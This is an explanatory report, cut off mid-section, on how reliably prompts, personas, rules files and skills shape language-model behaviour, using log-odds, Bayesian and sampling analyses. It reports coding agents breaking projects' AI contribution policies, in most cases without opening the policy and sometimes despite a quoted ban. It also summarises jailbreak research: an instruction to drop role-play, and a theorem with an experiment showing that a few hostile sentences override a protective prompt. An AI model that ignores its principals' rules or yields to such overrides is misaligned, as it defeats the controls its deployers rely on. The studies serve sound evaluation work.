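# How reliably prompts change the behaviour of language models

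## What a prompt can add to a trained model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chat assistants, customer-service bots and coding agents all run on such models. A company that trains a model cannot foresee what every customer will need from it, so the businesses that use it add their own instructions in plain language, such as "answer only questions about our products", "keep a neutral tone" or "never promise a refund". The model receives these instructions as text, alongside whatever the user types, and does not need to be retrained. This practice, called prompting, costs almost nothing, and anyone who can write can do it. A written instruction often changes how frequently a model behaves as intended, but it rarely makes the behaviour certain, which is easy to overlook when the first ten replies look fine.

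### Weights and context

Two things shape what a model writes next. One is its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training has fixed and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The other is its *context*, meaning all the text the model can read when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any files or search results that have come in along the way. (Chance enters too, because the program draws each word at random from candidates with different probabilities.)

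Training sets a model's weights in two phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pre-training. The model predicts how a document continues from its opening, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Over an enormous body of text, the model builds up a good deal of knowledge this way. For example, it needs arithmetic to continue a worked multiplication correctly, and some model of the people involved to continue a quarrel on a web forum. Marks and colleagues call such a modelled character a *persona*.

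A model that has only been pre-trained will act as a rough assistant if given the right context. One older method puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The most likely continuation is then another helpful answer, even though the model's weights have not changed.

Post-training, the second phase, changes the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Developers first train the model on ideal replies, some written by people and some by other models. The model then writes replies to a set of prompts, and a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, determines each reply's rating. Training then updates the weights to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The habits a deployer sees from the first day, such as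 politeness, refusals and sometimes an excessive readiness to agree, come largely from this phase. These habits are tendencies to give certain kinds of reply in certain kinds of context, not rules that the program looks up in the weights.

A business that rents access to a model usually cannot change its weights, so it influences the model by putting instructions in the context. The model already has tendencies of its own, and the instructions affect it only while they remain in the context.

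OpenAI used both a new prompt and different weights in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, caused the assistant to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company initially thought that several changes to training had combined badly, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Late on the Sunday after the release, staff changed the system prompt, which they said quickly reduced much of the harm. On the Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI gave no figure for the new prompt's effect. The prompt evidently helped, but the company did not regard it as a substitute for different weights.

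*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a controlled comparison between instilling beliefs by fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) and supplying the same beliefs in the prompt. The prompt contained a one-sentence statement, a persona description, or the description plus 8 to 32 of the training examples. Choices moved towards the belief in all ten models, by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points with the most effective prompt. The prompted belief also reproduced the effects of fine-tuning on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both with the small model Qwen3-8B, only fine-tuning worked.

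Prompting can also add to the effect of training. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) compares models with no intervention, with a prompt that names a value such as justice or curiosity, with training on that value, and with both. The combination gave the highest rate of value expression in every model.

Prompts do noticeably worse than training under pressure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used system prompts and training to give eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one, to three open models with under ten billion weights each. They then added instructions to the users' messages telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self, and a separate classifier judged whether the persona was still recognisable. The prompted models frequently went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant,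 while the trained models kept their personas best on average. The test was deliberately hostile and the models were small, so a persona that failed it might still hold up in ordinary customer service. Still, the result is some evidence that training can instil a persona more deeply than a prompt can.

### The forms a loaded framework takes

In this report, a *loaded framework* is any set of rules, principles or persona text that someone puts in the context to guide a model's behaviour. Several kinds are in common use, and they differ in who writes them and when they are added.

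The most familiar kind of prompt is the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions, which come before the user's messages in the context and which the model receives for every reply. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gathered real system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt, counting only rules that can be marked pass or fail. One of their test prompts sets up an assistant for writing sales emails and tells it not to engage with anything else. A user then asks for a cold email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o declined and offered help with sales emails instead, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Developers expect the system prompt to override conflicting user messages, but Mu and colleagues stress that models learn this precedence in training. It can fail because it is not a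 fixed rule in the software.

A *persona* is a description of a character for the model to play. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, alongside the other instructions. Each of Maiya and colleagues' personas consists of about ten first-person sentences about things like gentle teasing or admitting imperfections with humour. Other personas also include firm rules. One prompt in Mu and colleagues' collection creates Carlos, a duck in Baltimore harbour who may answer only in quacks and descriptions of his actions.

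A *list of principles* can be used in training or placed in the model's context. OpenAI's Model Spec, the best-known example, is mainly a training target. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to it, it is written primarily for people, and the company trains and evaluates its models against it. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation. A deployer can also put a list of principles directly in the context. The character-training experiment used one list in both ways. A teacher model wrote replies that followed the principles in its system prompt, and the student model learned from those replies to behave similarly without the principles in its context.

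Programmers who use coding agents write a *repository rules file*, a plain text file kept with a project's source code under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Coding tools load it at the start of a session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs*. The median length was between about 335 and 535 words depending on the tool, and the researchers describe the files as generally long and difficult to read. The contents were mostly practical. Of the files the researchers classified by content, 75.9% had instructions on testing and only 14.8% had instructions on security. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a rules file in the main project folder enters the context at launch, as a user message after the system prompt. One in a subfolder enters only when the agent works on a file there.

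The instructions in a *skill* may reach the model later still. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* lists product managers, analysts and domain experts among the people who write them. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the system prompt holds only the name and a short description of each installed skill. The full instructions enter the context when the model decides, based on the description, to issue a command to open the file. The model can load further files in the folder with another command. An agent may therefore have a skill installed and finish the job without reading its full instructions.

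### Rates, shifts and misses

In an invented example, a retailer's assistant sometimes promises customers refunds that nobody at the company has authorised. Staff run 1,000 test conversations in which the customer presses for a refund, and they find unauthorised promises in 400. They then add a line to the system prompt forbidding such promises, run the same model on the same requests, and find unauthorised promises in 80 conversations.

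The *behaviour rate* is the share of relevant occasions on which the model shows a specified behaviour. The behaviour here is the unauthorised promise, and its rate is 40% without the rule and 8% with it. The *baseline* is the behaviour rate of the same model on the same tasks without the framework, so 40%. The *shift* is the difference that the framework makes to the behaviour rate, and it means little until one states the scale. In percentage points the rate fell by 32. Relative to the baseline, four fifths of the promises disappeared. (Log-odds, a further scale, suits comparisons between very different baselines.)

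The *miss rate* is the share of relevant occasions on which the model does not behave as intended despite having the framework. The retailer wants no unauthorised promises, so each of the 80 is a miss and the miss rate is 8%. If a rule required every reply to include the complaints number, the misses would be the replies without it.

Most developers would rightly be pleased with this rule, but if these were real customers, 80 of them would have received a promise that the company never meant to make.

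The rule raised the number of conversations without a promise from 600 to 920, a net change of 320. The 92% compliance rate overstates the rule's effect because it doesn't subtract the conversations that contained no promise before the rule was added.

Under these definitions, the rate also depends on which conversations count as "relevant". Suppose the 1,000 refund requests were part of 10,000 conversations, and the other 9,000 customers only wanted to know the opening hours. Dividing the 80 misses by all 10,000 conversations lowers the rate from 8% to 0.8%, although the assistant is just as likely as before to promise money to the next person who asks for it.

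### Has an effect, usually works, always works

People who say that a prompt "works" may mean that it has some effect on the model's behaviour, that the model usually follows it, or that it guarantees the behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Showing that a framework has an effect requires comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without it, enough times to rule out luck. The retailer has such a comparison, and so does the experiment with prompted beliefs. The smallest effect in that experiment, 6.7 points, is real if the estimate holds up, but a model could shift that much and still mostly behave as it did before.

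To show that the model usually follows the framework, one needs the miss rate, on occasions that resemble actual use. A baseline is unnecessary for this, and a low miss rate therefore proves nothing about the framework's influence. An assistant with the instruction "never insult a customer" might comply 999 times in 1,000 and do exactly as well without it. The opposite combination also occurs. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, the target value justice appeared in around half or more of the outputs in every setting, while curiosity appeared in less than a quarter, even though the researchers had over 150,000 training examples for curiosity and only about 3,500 for justice. (These are not clean miss rates, since plenty of questions give no occasion for curiosity.)

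No number of good conversations can guarantee that an assistant will never break a rule. An assistant that breaks a rule once in 1,000 conversations on average has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through a test of 1,000 without a slip. A guarantee needs a mechanism that prevents the bad outcome whatever the model writes. Anthropic's documentation describes rules files as "context, not enforced configuration" and offers no assurance of strict compliance. For an action that must never happen, it recommends permission settings that the surrounding software enforces, or a hook, which is a small program that runs at a fixed point and can block the action. Even these cover only what a program can check. Software can stop the retailer's assistant from issuing a refund, but recognising every sentence that a customer might reasonably take as a promise is much harder, and a filter for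 such sentences would also miss some.

The difference matters most to someone who uses a prompt as a safeguard, because it affects which other protections they build. Anthropic's support site advises users to put hard constraints in the rules file, such as a rule that tests must never write to the production database, which holds a company's live data. This is sensible advice for making such accidents rarer. But a team that treats the rule as a guarantee may leave the agent with a password that lets it write to that database, when withholding the password would have blocked that route whether or not the agent followed the rule. An 8% miss rate on an instruction about tone means a few replies that sound a little off, but a single miss on the database rule may be enough to cause serious damage.

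## How words in the context change the probability of an act

The retailer's rule can prevent a promise only by making the words of a promise less probable.

### From scores to a reply

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the context it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually many thousands of them. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

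$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the *temperature*, which developers can often set. Lowering it shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a customer has just demanded a refund and the reply can start with only three tokens: "Yes" with a score of 2, "Sorry" with 1 and "Let" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The developer then adds the rule, which lowers the score of "Yes" to 0 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The probability of "Yes" falls to 21%, while "Sorry" rises to 58% and "Let" to 21%. "Sorry" and "Let" become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

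The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation for the next token. A promise takes many tokens and can be worded in many ways. The probability of one exact reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A reply of twenty tokens with a 95% chance each has only a 36% chance of coming out word for word. The probability of a promise is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that a customer could take as one, from "Yes, I've refunded you" to "the money should be with you by Friday". Nobody can list all these replies, so developers estimate the probability by running conversations and counting how many contain a promise.

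Each token also changes the probabilities of those after it. Once a reply has opened with "Yes", a promise is much more likely to follow, so a small change in the scores at the first token can determine the whole reply. The same applies to an agent's actions, because an agent deletes a file by writing a command, token by token, which the surrounding software then runs.

### One push from different baselines

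The *log-odds* of a behaviour are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), where *p* is its probability. They are 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. This scale suits softmax. In the example, the score of "Yes" fell by 2 and its log-odds also fell by exactly 2, whereas the 46-percentage-point fall in its probability depended on the scores of the other tokens.

A prompt that raises the log-odds of some behaviour by 2 has these effects:

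| Baseline | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Rate after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −2.6 | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −0.2 | 45.1% | 35.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The prompt multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in every row. A developer who tried it on the 50% task would call it powerful, but one who tried it on the 1% task would probably give up on it, since the behaviour still fails to appear 93% of the time. The prompt may be most valuable in practice in the bottom row, despite the smallest gain in percentage points, because it cuts misses from 10 in 1,000 to about 1.4 in 1,000.

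The retailer's rule, which took unauthorised promises from 40% to 8%, amounts to a push of about −2. With more insistent customers and a baseline of 90%, a push of −2 would leave promises in 55% of conversations. The staff might conclude that the rule had stopped working when only the customers had changed. (Nothing in softmax forces a rule to have the same push on every task, and a push computed from test counts is an estimate with its own error.)

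Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They used a neutral prompt and one that drew attention to contradictions, and counted how many of the true contradictions each model found with each prompt. The last column converts their figures to log-odds.

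| Model | Neutral prompt | Contradiction prompt | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.9% | 44.6% | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.7% | 45.2% | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 97.0% | 16.3 | 2.0 |

Measured in percentage points, the prompt had the largest effect on Mistral and about equal effects on Qwen3 and SmolLM2. Measured in log-odds, it had the largest effect on Qwen3, three times as large as on SmolLM2. The prompt also made Qwen3 more likely to answer "contradiction" when that answer was wrong. Qwen3 correctly recognised only 77.8% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow, down from 87.4% with the neutral prompt.

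### Context as evidence

The arithmetic does not explain why a sentence about refunds lowers the score of "Yes". One influential explanation is based on pre-training, where the words so far are evidence about what kind of document the model has to continue. On this view, a prompt works by making some kinds of text, or some characters, more probable sources of what comes next.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this effect for prompts that consist of examples. It gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt doesn't state that the task is to give a nationality, but biographies in the training text often move from a name to a nationality,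 and the examples fit that pattern better than others. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian explanation of this kind, in which evidence updates prior probabilities.

In the mathematics, the model's prediction is an average over hidden "concepts", with each concept weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

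As examples accumulate, the model gives more weight to the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that its predictions then approach the best possible accuracy, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. The proof applies to an idealised setting in which simple statistical processes (hidden Markov models) generate all the training text and the model has learned it perfectly.

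In an experiment with small models trained on artificial text from five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Learning from the prompt failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. If the second failure carries over to large models, a prompt can select among patterns learned in training but has trouble creating a new one. Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which would not happen if the model treated them as independent pieces of evidence.

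Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the idea to ordinary chat models and to characters. For a character *c*, its alternative *c′* (any other way of behaving) and a context *x*, Bayes' rule in log-odds form is a plain sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

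The first term on the right is the log-odds before any context, which training sets. The second term is the evidence, which measures how much better the context fits the character than the alternative. A push of +2 is two units of evidence, and the table of baselines follows from the equation.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that it does not normally adopt, such as a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The researchers placed up to 128 exchanges before a question, in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. As they added examples, persona-matching answers were rare at first, rose steeply around the 50% mark and then levelled off, much as the formula predicts. Each extra example added a little less evidence than the one before.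 On data not used to fit the formula, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98.

The fit is very good, although the held-out data came from the same personas and the researchers fitted the formula to averages rather than to single questions. They tested only a few models of similar size, and only choices with two sides. An S-shaped curve also doesn't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference, since any process that adds up influences on the log-odds scale would produce one. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that argues against the Bayesian reading. An ideal Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation, and the study found that language models' predictions don't meet this condition.

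For someone writing a system prompt, the main limitation of both sets of experiments is that they used worked examples. A rule such as "never promise a refund" is an instruction, and post-trained models have been specifically trained to follow instructions. It seems reasonable to think of the rule as evidence that a careful employee is speaking, and this explains why a few sentences of character description can affect replies on topics they never mention. But the experiments support the additive picture for many consistent examples, and a developer can't use them to work out how many units of evidence a sentence of instruction is worth.

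### What activations add

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour without adding any text. While a model processes a context, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. They recorded the activations for inputs that fitted a persona and for inputs that did not, and subtracted one average from the other to get a *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations during later runs.

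Within a moderate range of strengths, the persona's log-odds changed roughly in proportion to the amount of steering added. The effects of steering and examples added together, so a model steered towards the persona needed fewer examples to reach the same rate. The researchers interpret steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence, and a single formula covered both. This makes it more plausible that the log-odds description corresponds to something inside the model. With behavioural evidence alone, the description could have been just a convenient way to draw the curve.

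Steering usually worked in only one layer of the network or a few, very large additions broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on the model phi-4-mini-instruct. A successful intervention also doesn't show that a system prompt moves the activations along the same direction. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used such directions to monitor and control character traits, and monitoring may prove more useful to deployers than control. A hundred test conversations cannot reliably distinguish a behaviour rate of 1% from one of 0.001%, although the two are about 7 apart in log-odds and the model at 1% needs much less further evidence before the behaviour becomes likely. A well-calibrated internal measurement could reveal the difference before the behaviour appears.

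### A finite guardrail

If context works by adding evidence, later text can outweigh an earlier instruction. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem about hostile users. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's output distribution as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

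*P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of *P*₋ before any prompt. The theorem requires α to be above zero, however small, and *P*₋ to score badly on average whatever the prompt. It also requires the two components to stay distinguishable, meaning that each sentence typical of *P*₋ raises the log-odds of *P*₋ against *P*₊ by at least a fixed amount β on average.

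Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the whole model as close as one likes to behaving as badly as the ill-behaved component. The prompt needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences, where ε is the remaining gap in the average score. Because α enters only through its logarithm, training that makes the bad component a million times rarer adds just 13.8/β sentences to the attack. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for the Llama family, so the gain is under three sentences.

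A second theorem covers models with a protective system prompt. Under some further assumptions, a long enough attack is still guaranteed to succeed, and the length needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, the researchers fine-tuned a version of the model to behave badly, then prompted the original model with sentences from that version. A few sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

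The mixture is the assumption most open to doubt. A real model need not contain a component that stays bad in every context, even though any distribution can be written as a sum of parts. Wolf and colleagues had to use fine-tuned stand-ins because they had no way to extract the true components, and an attacker has no way to extract them either. The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence, so it does not directly cover harm spread over a long answer. Most importantly, it proves that a harmful prompt exists but not how often users will type one. A retailer's customers mostly want refunds, and few will paste in several sentences from a badly behaved model. The result therefore shows that a system prompt is no guarantee against a determined attacker, but the miss rate in ordinary service still has to be measured.

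### Is a nonzero probability enough to worry about?

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential function is always positive. This fact is often used to argue that no prompt can guarantee anything, but it proves very little, since the probability can be negligible. If a forbidden token's score is 40 below the leading token's, its probability is less than about 4 in a billion billion, which is so small that no retailer will ever see the token and the prompt is, for practical purposes, a guarantee.

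Developers can also make the probability of some tokens exactly zero. Under *nucleus sampling*, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and discards the rest before drawing one. *Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a required format. If an assistant's only permitted outputs are "approve" and "escalate", it cannot write a sentence promising money, whatever the customer types, but it can still choose "approve" when it should escalate. Discarding improbable tokens does not help once the context has made a bad reply probable, which is why, according to Wolf and colleagues, their attack also works under nucleus sampling.

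A better reason for doubt is that a prompt's push is finite and differs from one situation to the next. Suppose the retailer finds a much stronger rule, with a push of −6. In ordinary conversations, it cuts the rate of unauthorised promises from 40% to 0.17%. But in one conversation in a hundred, the customer's story raises the log-odds of a promise by 5, which brings the rate back up to about 20%. These few conversations produce more than half of all the unauthorised promises, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversations would underestimate the miss rate by more than half.

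The same prompt can make an act more likely in one model and less likely in another. Kim and colleagues also tried a prompt that drew attention to whether the second sentence follows from the first. It raised SmolLM2's success on such pairs from 91.6% to 99.4% but slightly lowered Mistral's, from 91.0% to 89.2%. A prompt's effect may also fade within a single long session as other text accumulates.

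### Variation between samples and between inputs

An 8% miss rate can arise in very different ways. Each of the retailer's 1,000 conversations may have had an 8% chance of ending in a promise, and 80 happened to do so. Or 80 customers may have used wordings that always produce a promise, while the other 920 used wordings that never do. Running each conversation once gives the same count in either case. Running each one twenty times would distinguish the two, because in the second case the same 80 conversations would end in a promise every time.

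Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out the distinction with a standard identity from statistics:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

*A* is the outcome (1 for a promise, 0 for none), *x* is the input and ε stands for the random draws. The first term on the right measures how much the rate varies between inputs, and the second measures the variation between repeated samples of the same input. In the retailer's case, the total is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074, whether the variation comes entirely from sampling, because every conversation carries the same 8% risk, or entirely from the inputs, because 80 wordings always fail and the rest never do.

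With a uniform 8% risk, software that detects every promise and asks for a fresh reply would bring the rate down to 0.64% with a single retry, but retrying would achieve nothing if the risk came from 80 wordings that always fail. Wang notes that averaging over repeated answers reduces only the variation that comes from sampling, so a thousand runs of one test question give a precise rate for that question but no information about the next customer's.

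Variation between inputs can also make a real push look small. Suppose half the inputs in a task have a baseline of 1% and the other half 99%. A push of +2 moves the two halves to 6.9% and 99.9%, so the overall rate rises from 50% to only 53%, rather than the 88% the table gives for a baseline of 50%. The prompt had its full effect on every input, but the baselines were too far from 50% for the probabilities to change much. Something similar may explain Kim and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 gave the same answer to about three quarters of the sentence pairs across four quite different prompts.

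The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes separate terms for the input, the wording of the prompt and the interaction between them. For anyone refining a rule, the interaction matters most, because a rewording can improve results with some customers and worsen them with others without changing the average.

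### Temperature 0

Many developers set the temperature to 0, hoping for consistent behaviour. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at 0, and by convention the program takes the highest-scoring token at every step instead. This method, called *greedy decoding*, removes the random draw, which causes most of the variation between repeated samples.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes none of the variation between inputs. A customer whose wording makes "Yes" the most likely opening will get "Yes" on every attempt. Greedy decoding also turns slight preferences into fixed outcomes. If one token decides between a promise and a refusal, and the promise has a 51% chance, the customer always gets the promise. A rule that lowers this chance to 49% stops the promise altogether. For a different customer, a rule might lower the chance from 95% to 55% and change nothing visible.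 A test at temperature 0 can therefore make a rule with a small effect on the probabilities look decisive and a rule with a large effect look useless, depending on what the probabilities were without the rule.

Computer arithmetic can keep even the repeated samples from matching exactly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, but doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. A company that hosts a model processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request to the same model can therefore receive very slightly different scores at different times of day, even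 without a random draw.

These differences usually don't matter until two tokens are almost tied for most likely, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Then a change in the last digit can swap their order, and everything after that token follows from a different context. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) documents this for a single prompt with the model Qwen3-8B, which shows only that it can happen. The reply was the same when the prompt was run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 it changed from the 58th token onwards.

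Larger tests suggest that it can be frequent, at least for long answers at low precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on mathematics problems across several computing configurations. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point between configurations in a common 16-bit number format, against 2.2% in a more precise 32-bit format. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found different outputs for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. However, a different output is often only a different phrasing. The difference matters to the retailer when the near-tie is between a promise and a refusal, and these percentages don't measure how often that happens.

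Fixing the random seed does not help here, because random sampling is not the cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recommends running the model on software that gives each request the same result regardless of the other requests in its batch. With such software and greedy decoding, the retailer's assistant would give the same reply every time it received the same conversation, even if that reply promised a refund.

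## Whether the framework is in view when it is needed

A rule can make a promise less probable only if the rule is in the context when the model computes its scores. This is rarely a problem for the retailer's chat assistant, because the software sends the system prompt with every request. When an agent spends an hour on a codebase or an inbox, its instructions are less certain to be in the context. They may be in a file that the agent never opens, or the software may remove them when it shortens a long session. Even an instruction that stays in the context can have less influence on the fifteenth function the agent writes than on the first.

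### Policy files that agents leave unopened

Some open-source projects now have rules about AI-written contributions. The rules may ban such contributions, or ask contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a human. They are often in a contributing guide or a separate policy file, where a conscientious human contributor would look. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether coding agents look there too.

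They gave four agents 106 bug reports from 49 such projects. Each agent consisted of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and assembles its context. The agent had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a description for the project's maintainers. The request mentioned no policy. In 347 runs, the relevant rule was outside the files that the harness loads automatically. The agent opened the file containing the rule in 12 of those runs, or 3.5%.

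Yang and colleagues counted 248 violations, and in 242 of them the agent had not opened the policy. Reading it would not have prevented them all, since the agents mostly contributed even when the researchers quoted a ban to them. An agent can also comply with a rule it has never read, and someone who saw only a high compliance rate would probably credit the rule. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of its runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%. Yang and colleagues attribute these rates to what each agent does by default.

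The agent probably left the files unopened because its job is to resolve the bug report, and nothing in the report leads to the policy.

### Skills that agents do not invoke

A skill gives the agent more of a hint than a policy file does, because the skill's name and description are in the context from the start, but the agent still has to decide to open the skill. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) defines the *invocation rate* as the share of repeated, identical trials in which the agent invokes the relevant skill.

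Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured something close to this for 18 combinations of model and harness. They ran 87 tasks three times each, with skills prepared by people who knew the subject, and the task instructions never named the skills. Depending on the combination, the agent opened at least one of the task's skills in 46.4% to 99.2% of trials. The counts for all 18 add up to 73%. Three of the models ran in two harnesses:

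| Model | Harness | Trials with a skill opened | Success, all trials | Success when opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54.0% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.9% |

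Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck. This seems right for most combinations, because trials in which the agent opened a skill succeeded only a few percentage points more often than trials overall, and many failures came after the agent had read the instructions. Gemini in OpenHands is an exception. Its figures imply a success rate of about 34% in the trials where it opened no skill, almost exactly its rate with no skills installed (33.8%). The agent chose when to open a skill, so trials with and without an opened skill may differ in difficulty, but nearly half the trials seem to have got no benefit from instructions the agent could have opened with one command.

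*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for agents that look for flaws in blockchain programs. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. DeepSeek's rate stayed near zero in other harnesses, and the paper calls skill triggering a primary bottleneck and attributes it mainly to the model. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened skills in 69.3% of its SkillsBench trials, and Gemini's rate there fell by 36 points when only the harness changed. One possible reason is that the audits offered 83 skills, while SkillsBench supplied a bundle selected for each task. An invocation rate measured with one set of skills is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another set.

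If an agent often leaves a skill unopened, developers can put the same material in a file that always loads. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, compared the two arrangements. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* gives success rates of 100% with a compressed AGENTS.md file and at most 79% with the skill. Vercel was testing documentation for its own product, and a single test would not show that the always-loaded file takes up context in every session, including those that don't need it.

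The wording of a skill also affects whether the agent opens it, but only the part the agent sees before deciding. Lee and colleagues point out that editing the body of a skill cannot change that decision. They cite a survey of public skills in which 26.4% had no description to choose by, and an experiment that excluded 64 of 600 skills because the agent never opened them when they had their original descriptions.

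Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials to find out which changes to names, descriptions and tasks affect whether an agent opens a skill. They have published the plan but no results. Before the main trials, each skill must pass a test in Claude Code in which the agent opens it in 60 trials out of 60. Even a perfect score would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above 95%. If a job needs four skills and an agent opens each with a probability of 60%, independently and with no second chance, they calculate that it opens all four only 13% of the time.

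### Compression, and an instruction to wait

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its *context window*. A long session eventually fills the window, and the software has to make room. It can delete the oldest messages, or have a model summarise the older part of the session and replace that part with the summary. The second method is called *compaction*.

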